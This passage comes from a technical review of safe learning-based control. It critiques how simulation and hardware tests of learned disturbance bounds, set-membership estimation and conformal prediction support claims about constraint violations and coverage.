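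The enlarged box almost certainly covers better than the hull here, but the test conditions favour it. The controller uses the exact A and B, the components of the disturbance are independent, and the engineer has assumed the right family of distributions. A test in which the engineer assumed the wrong family would have been more informative.

### Two vehicles in a platoon

Gao and colleagues simulated a vehicle that follows another at a fixed distance. The state is the error in the distance and the difference in speed. The leader's future acceleration is unknown, so the controller treats it as part of the disturbance, together with the modelling errors of both vehicles.

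With 30 initial residuals, the learned sets were much smaller than the assumed worst-case set, and the controller could plan from more states. In a test of three controllers from two chosen starting states, the controller with separate scales for each facet kept within its limits from both. The researchers' earlier controller, which had a single scale, broke an acceleration limit when started from one of them. A conventional tube controller that used the worst-case set found no feasible plan from either.

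In the main robustness test, the follower started at the edge of the region from which it could plan. The test included 100 runs for each of three amounts of initial data.

| Initial residuals | Proven bound on the miss rate per step | Speed difference at the start | Runs feasible throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 17.4% | 6.68 | 100 of 100 |
| 1,000 | 1.74% | 6.58 | 100 of 100 |
| 10,000 | 0.17% | 6.45 | 100 of 100 |

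The distance error was the same in all three cases, but as the set W grew with the data, the greatest starting speed difference from which the follower could plan fell by about 3%. This is a small loss for a hundredfold reduction in the proven miss rate.

A perfect record over 100 runs still allows a failure rate of 3% per run, so it cannot confirm the smallest of the three bounds. The test also measures feasibility rather than coverage. If the set learned from 100 residuals missed 17.4% of disturbances, a ten-step run would contain at least one miss 85% of the time. Either the true miss rate was much lower than the bound or most misses did no harm, but the results do not show which. However, Gao and colleagues point out that feasibility at every step implies that the vehicle kept within its limits, so the 300 runs are direct evidence about violations.

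Computation time may be a practical obstacle. The new controller took an average of 0.24 seconds per step, compared with 0.41 for the earlier one and 0.03 for the conventional one. A vehicle that updates its plan ten times a second would need a faster version. Most of the time went into finding the largest effect of the learned set on the tube, a calculation that Gao and colleagues expect to speed up with parallel computing.

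The theory behind the bounds also assumes that disturbances are independent, but a leader's acceleration is unlikely to be independent from one step to the next, because a driver who brakes hard usually keeps braking for several steps. Even a large set of residuals from steady motorway driving would contain few such episodes.

### The size of a parameter set

Li and colleagues tested the other use of set membership, in which the disturbance bound is given and the data narrow down the model. Their main example is a linear model of the pitching and forward motion of a Boeing 747, with four states and two inputs. Each component of the disturbance lies between −2 and 2. They repeated the experiment with ten random seeds, for uniform and for truncated normal disturbances, and compared four ways of finding a set of possible models:

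| Method | Disturbance bound |
|---|---|
| Set membership with a tight bound | The true value, 2 |
| Set membership with a loose bound | 2, 3, 5 or 10 times the true value |
| Set membership with a learned bound | Estimated from the data, plus a safety margin |
| Least squares with a 90% confidence region | None needed |

With either the tight or the learned bound, the parameter set was smaller than the least-squares region and shrank faster. Part of this advantage may come from how Li and colleagues calculated the least-squares region. They used whichever of two published formulas gave the smaller region. Both formulas rest on general inequalities that can be quite conservative, so the true 90% region could be smaller than the one they plotted.

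The learned bound approached the true value from above, so it was valid in these runs. But the authors set its safety margin by hand, using a single factor of 0.01 in place of the unknown constants in their formula. For this aircraft, the margin is 2.88 times the size of the largest observed state, divided by the number of transitions. The result can be checked in simulation because the true bound is known, which would not be the case for a real aircraft. Ten successful runs are also consistent with a failure rate of up to 26%.

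Li and colleagues tested whether a smaller uncertainty set improves control, using the scalar system x₊ = 1.2x + 0.9u + w with disturbances of up to 0.1. The controller started with only a range for each coefficient, 1 to 1.2 for the first and 0.9 to 1.1 for the second. It had to follow a target that swung slowly between −8 and 8. With set membership, the controller's path soon matched that of a controller given both exact coefficients, while the least-squares version took longer.

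This supports the claim that faster learning leads to better performance. It is a weak test of safety, because the state had to stay between −10 and 10 and the target was always at least 2 away from either limit, which is 20 times the largest disturbance.

### Simulations with a wrong model

In the tests most relevant to the cubic example, the controller enters a region where its model is wrong. Srinivasan and colleagues trained a neural network to predict the motion of a simulated car on two separate strips of ground. The car then had to drive from one strip to the other, around an obstacle. In the gap between the strips, the researchers changed the car's acceleration and made its steering pull towards the obstacle. The training data reflected neither change.

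The study compared three controllers. One treats the learned model as exact and does not tighten its limits. The other two use weighted conformal prediction, but one encloses the model error in a ball and the other in an ellipsoid whose shape varies with the state. The study also tested a simulated quadcopter, which had to avoid a sphere surrounded by a thin shell of unfamiliar air where downward acceleration was stronger.

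| Test | Failures without tightening | Failures with a ball | Failures with an ellipsoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car on familiar ground | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Car crossing the gap | 2 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Quadcopter | 6 of 10 | No result | 2 of 10 |

One of the two quadcopter failures with the ellipsoid was a numerical problem that did not lead to a collision.

The ellipsoids did better in these tests, but each controller had only ten runs. If the car were equally safe with ellipsoids and without any tightening, both of the failures in its 20 runs would occur without tightening about 24% of the time by chance. For the quadcopter, chance would produce a gap at least this large in favour of the ellipsoid about 8% of the time. When the car crossed the gap, its closest approach to the obstacle averaged 1.46 metres with the ellipsoid and 1.32 without tightening. Using the ellipsoid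 more than doubled the computing time, from 54 to 130 milliseconds per step.

The coverage results are more informative than the failure counts. Within the training region, the ellipsoids contained the prediction error in more than the targeted 99.33% of steps. When Srinivasan and colleagues ran a car whose start and goal both lay outside that region, the errors at first fell outside the predicted ellipsoids. They returned inside only gradually, as the controller added its new errors to the calibration data.

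Coverage recovered more slowly with a larger initial dataset, in tests using 2,250 to 4,250 calibration points. As in the cubic example, extra data from familiar states made the bound narrower but not more accurate. The old points also outweigh the first few new ones, so the bound takes longer to adjust. The car still reached its goal, so a test that recorded only success would have missed the loss of coverage.

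*Learning safety in model-based Reinforcement Learning using MPC and Gaussian Processes* counts unsafe flights directly and has a much larger sample. A simulated quadrotor flies to a target through three wind currents, each strongest at a different altitude. All eight physical parameters in the controller's model start out wrong by about 20%. The learning algorithm can adjust only the gravitational constant, the thrust coefficient and a safety margin on the limits.

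Airaldi and co-authors compared ordinary Q-learning with two versions that use a Gaussian process to avoid unsafe settings. One version began with no data, and the other with five results from earlier simulations. They ran 100 simulations of each version, with 50 flights per simulation. The two safer versions reduced the number of unsafe flights by 57% and 64%. They also learned faster because they spent fewer flights on bad settings. All three versions ended with costs about 20% higher than those of a controller with an exact model.

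The reduction is unlikely to be due to chance, given the number of flights. But more than a third of the unsafe flights remained, and many of the problems arose early. The version that started without data initially had to lower its required probability of safety well below the intended 90%. Having five earlier results avoided most of this, which suggests that a few deliberately cautious test flights would be worthwhile.

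Airaldi and co-authors also compared their method with a learner whose only protection is a penalty for violations. They did not fly the same drone with a robust controller and a learned disturbance set W. Their results therefore show that learning which settings are safe is better than relying on a penalty alone, but not whether it is better than learning W.

*Residual-Conservative Model Predictive Path Integral Control* adjusts the controller's margin to the size of recent residuals. On a simulated point mass and a two-joint robot arm, the controller had larger safety margins and more successful runs than it did without the adjustment.

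### A robot arm with real model error

In all of these tests, researchers wrote the equations of the true system, so the tests did not include the unplanned errors of a physical machine. Liu, Zhang and Lin (2026), in *Robust Operational Space Control with Conformal Disturbance Bounds for Safe Redundant Manipulation*, tested a controller on a Franka Research 3, a robot arm with seven joints. The controller's model of the arm is inaccurate because of friction, changes in the load and imprecise estimates of the arm's mass, and people may also push the arm.

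Liu and colleagues learn a bound on how fast the disturbance can change, rather than a polytope. Their controller measures the position of the arm's tip and uses an observer, a small model that runs alongside the machine, to estimate the total disturbance. It then cancels the estimated disturbance. The estimate lags behind the true value, and the lag matters more when the disturbance changes quickly, so the controller needs the bound to keep the arm away from a wall. It sets the bound to a high quantile of the rates of change in a sliding window of recent data.

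A robot arm followed its path to within millimetres while the controller ran 1,000 times a second. In one task, the arm traced the letters "AIR". It strayed less from the reference path than it did with a conventional controller or with a neural network trained to predict the residual. This is evidence that a data-based bound can work at the speed a real robot requires.

However, an arm can follow its path closely even if its disturbance bound often fails. At 1,000 control steps a second, a bound that failed 5% of the time would fail 50 times a second. Most of these failures would probably be small, brief and harmless, but some might not be.

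The conformal guarantee also assumes that the rates in the window are exchangeable. If a person bumps the arm after a quiet period, a one-second window contains only rates from before the bump, so the bound is too small when the bump occurs. The guarantee also applies to the rate just measured, which is already in the window, while safety requires a bound on the next rate. The two rates are nearly the same in steady conditions but differ at the moment of a bump.

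### Chosen disturbances and real ones

In a simulation, the experimenter knows the true support and can compare W with it directly, as Zanon and Gros did with their octagon. Repeating a run also takes little effort, and extending the 100 runs of Gao and colleagues to 10,000 could lower the upper bound on the failure rate from 3% to 0.03%.

The weakness of simulation is that the researchers also choose the disturbance. Uniform noise, used in the evaporator simulation and in tests by Bujarbaruah and colleagues and Li and colleagues, fills out a learned set quickly. Real disturbances may include a rare gust or a sticking valve that is absent from thousands of ordinary steps. More simulated runs would give a more precise failure rate under uniform noise, but that rate would be no more relevant to such a plant. Even in the tests with a wrong model, the researchers chose where the model would be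 wrong and by how much.

Hardware tests can produce a lot of data but allow few independent runs. A robot arm that runs at 1,000 steps a second produces 600,000 residuals in ten minutes. If each disturbance lasts about half a second, these contain only about 1,200 roughly independent values, all from the same arm on the same day. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of runs end in a violation, an engineer needs 299 runs without one. At five minutes per run, this takes about 25 hours. A limit of 0.1% would take about 250 hours, and any change to the controller during testing would restart the count.

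Counting coverage failures on hardware takes much less effort than counting violations, because the controller already computes each residual and compares it with W. It only has to record the result, along with the state and action, before it enlarges W. A check made after the update would always show perfect coverage, because the enlarged W contains every past residual.

An engineer can also replay recorded residuals in a simulator to test many more missions. This preserves the real sizes of the errors, and replaying them in long blocks preserves some of their dependence over time, but their dependence on the state is lost. In the cubic example, a simulator that replayed residuals recorded at |s| ≤ 0.5 would show no violations at the target that takes the real system past its limit.
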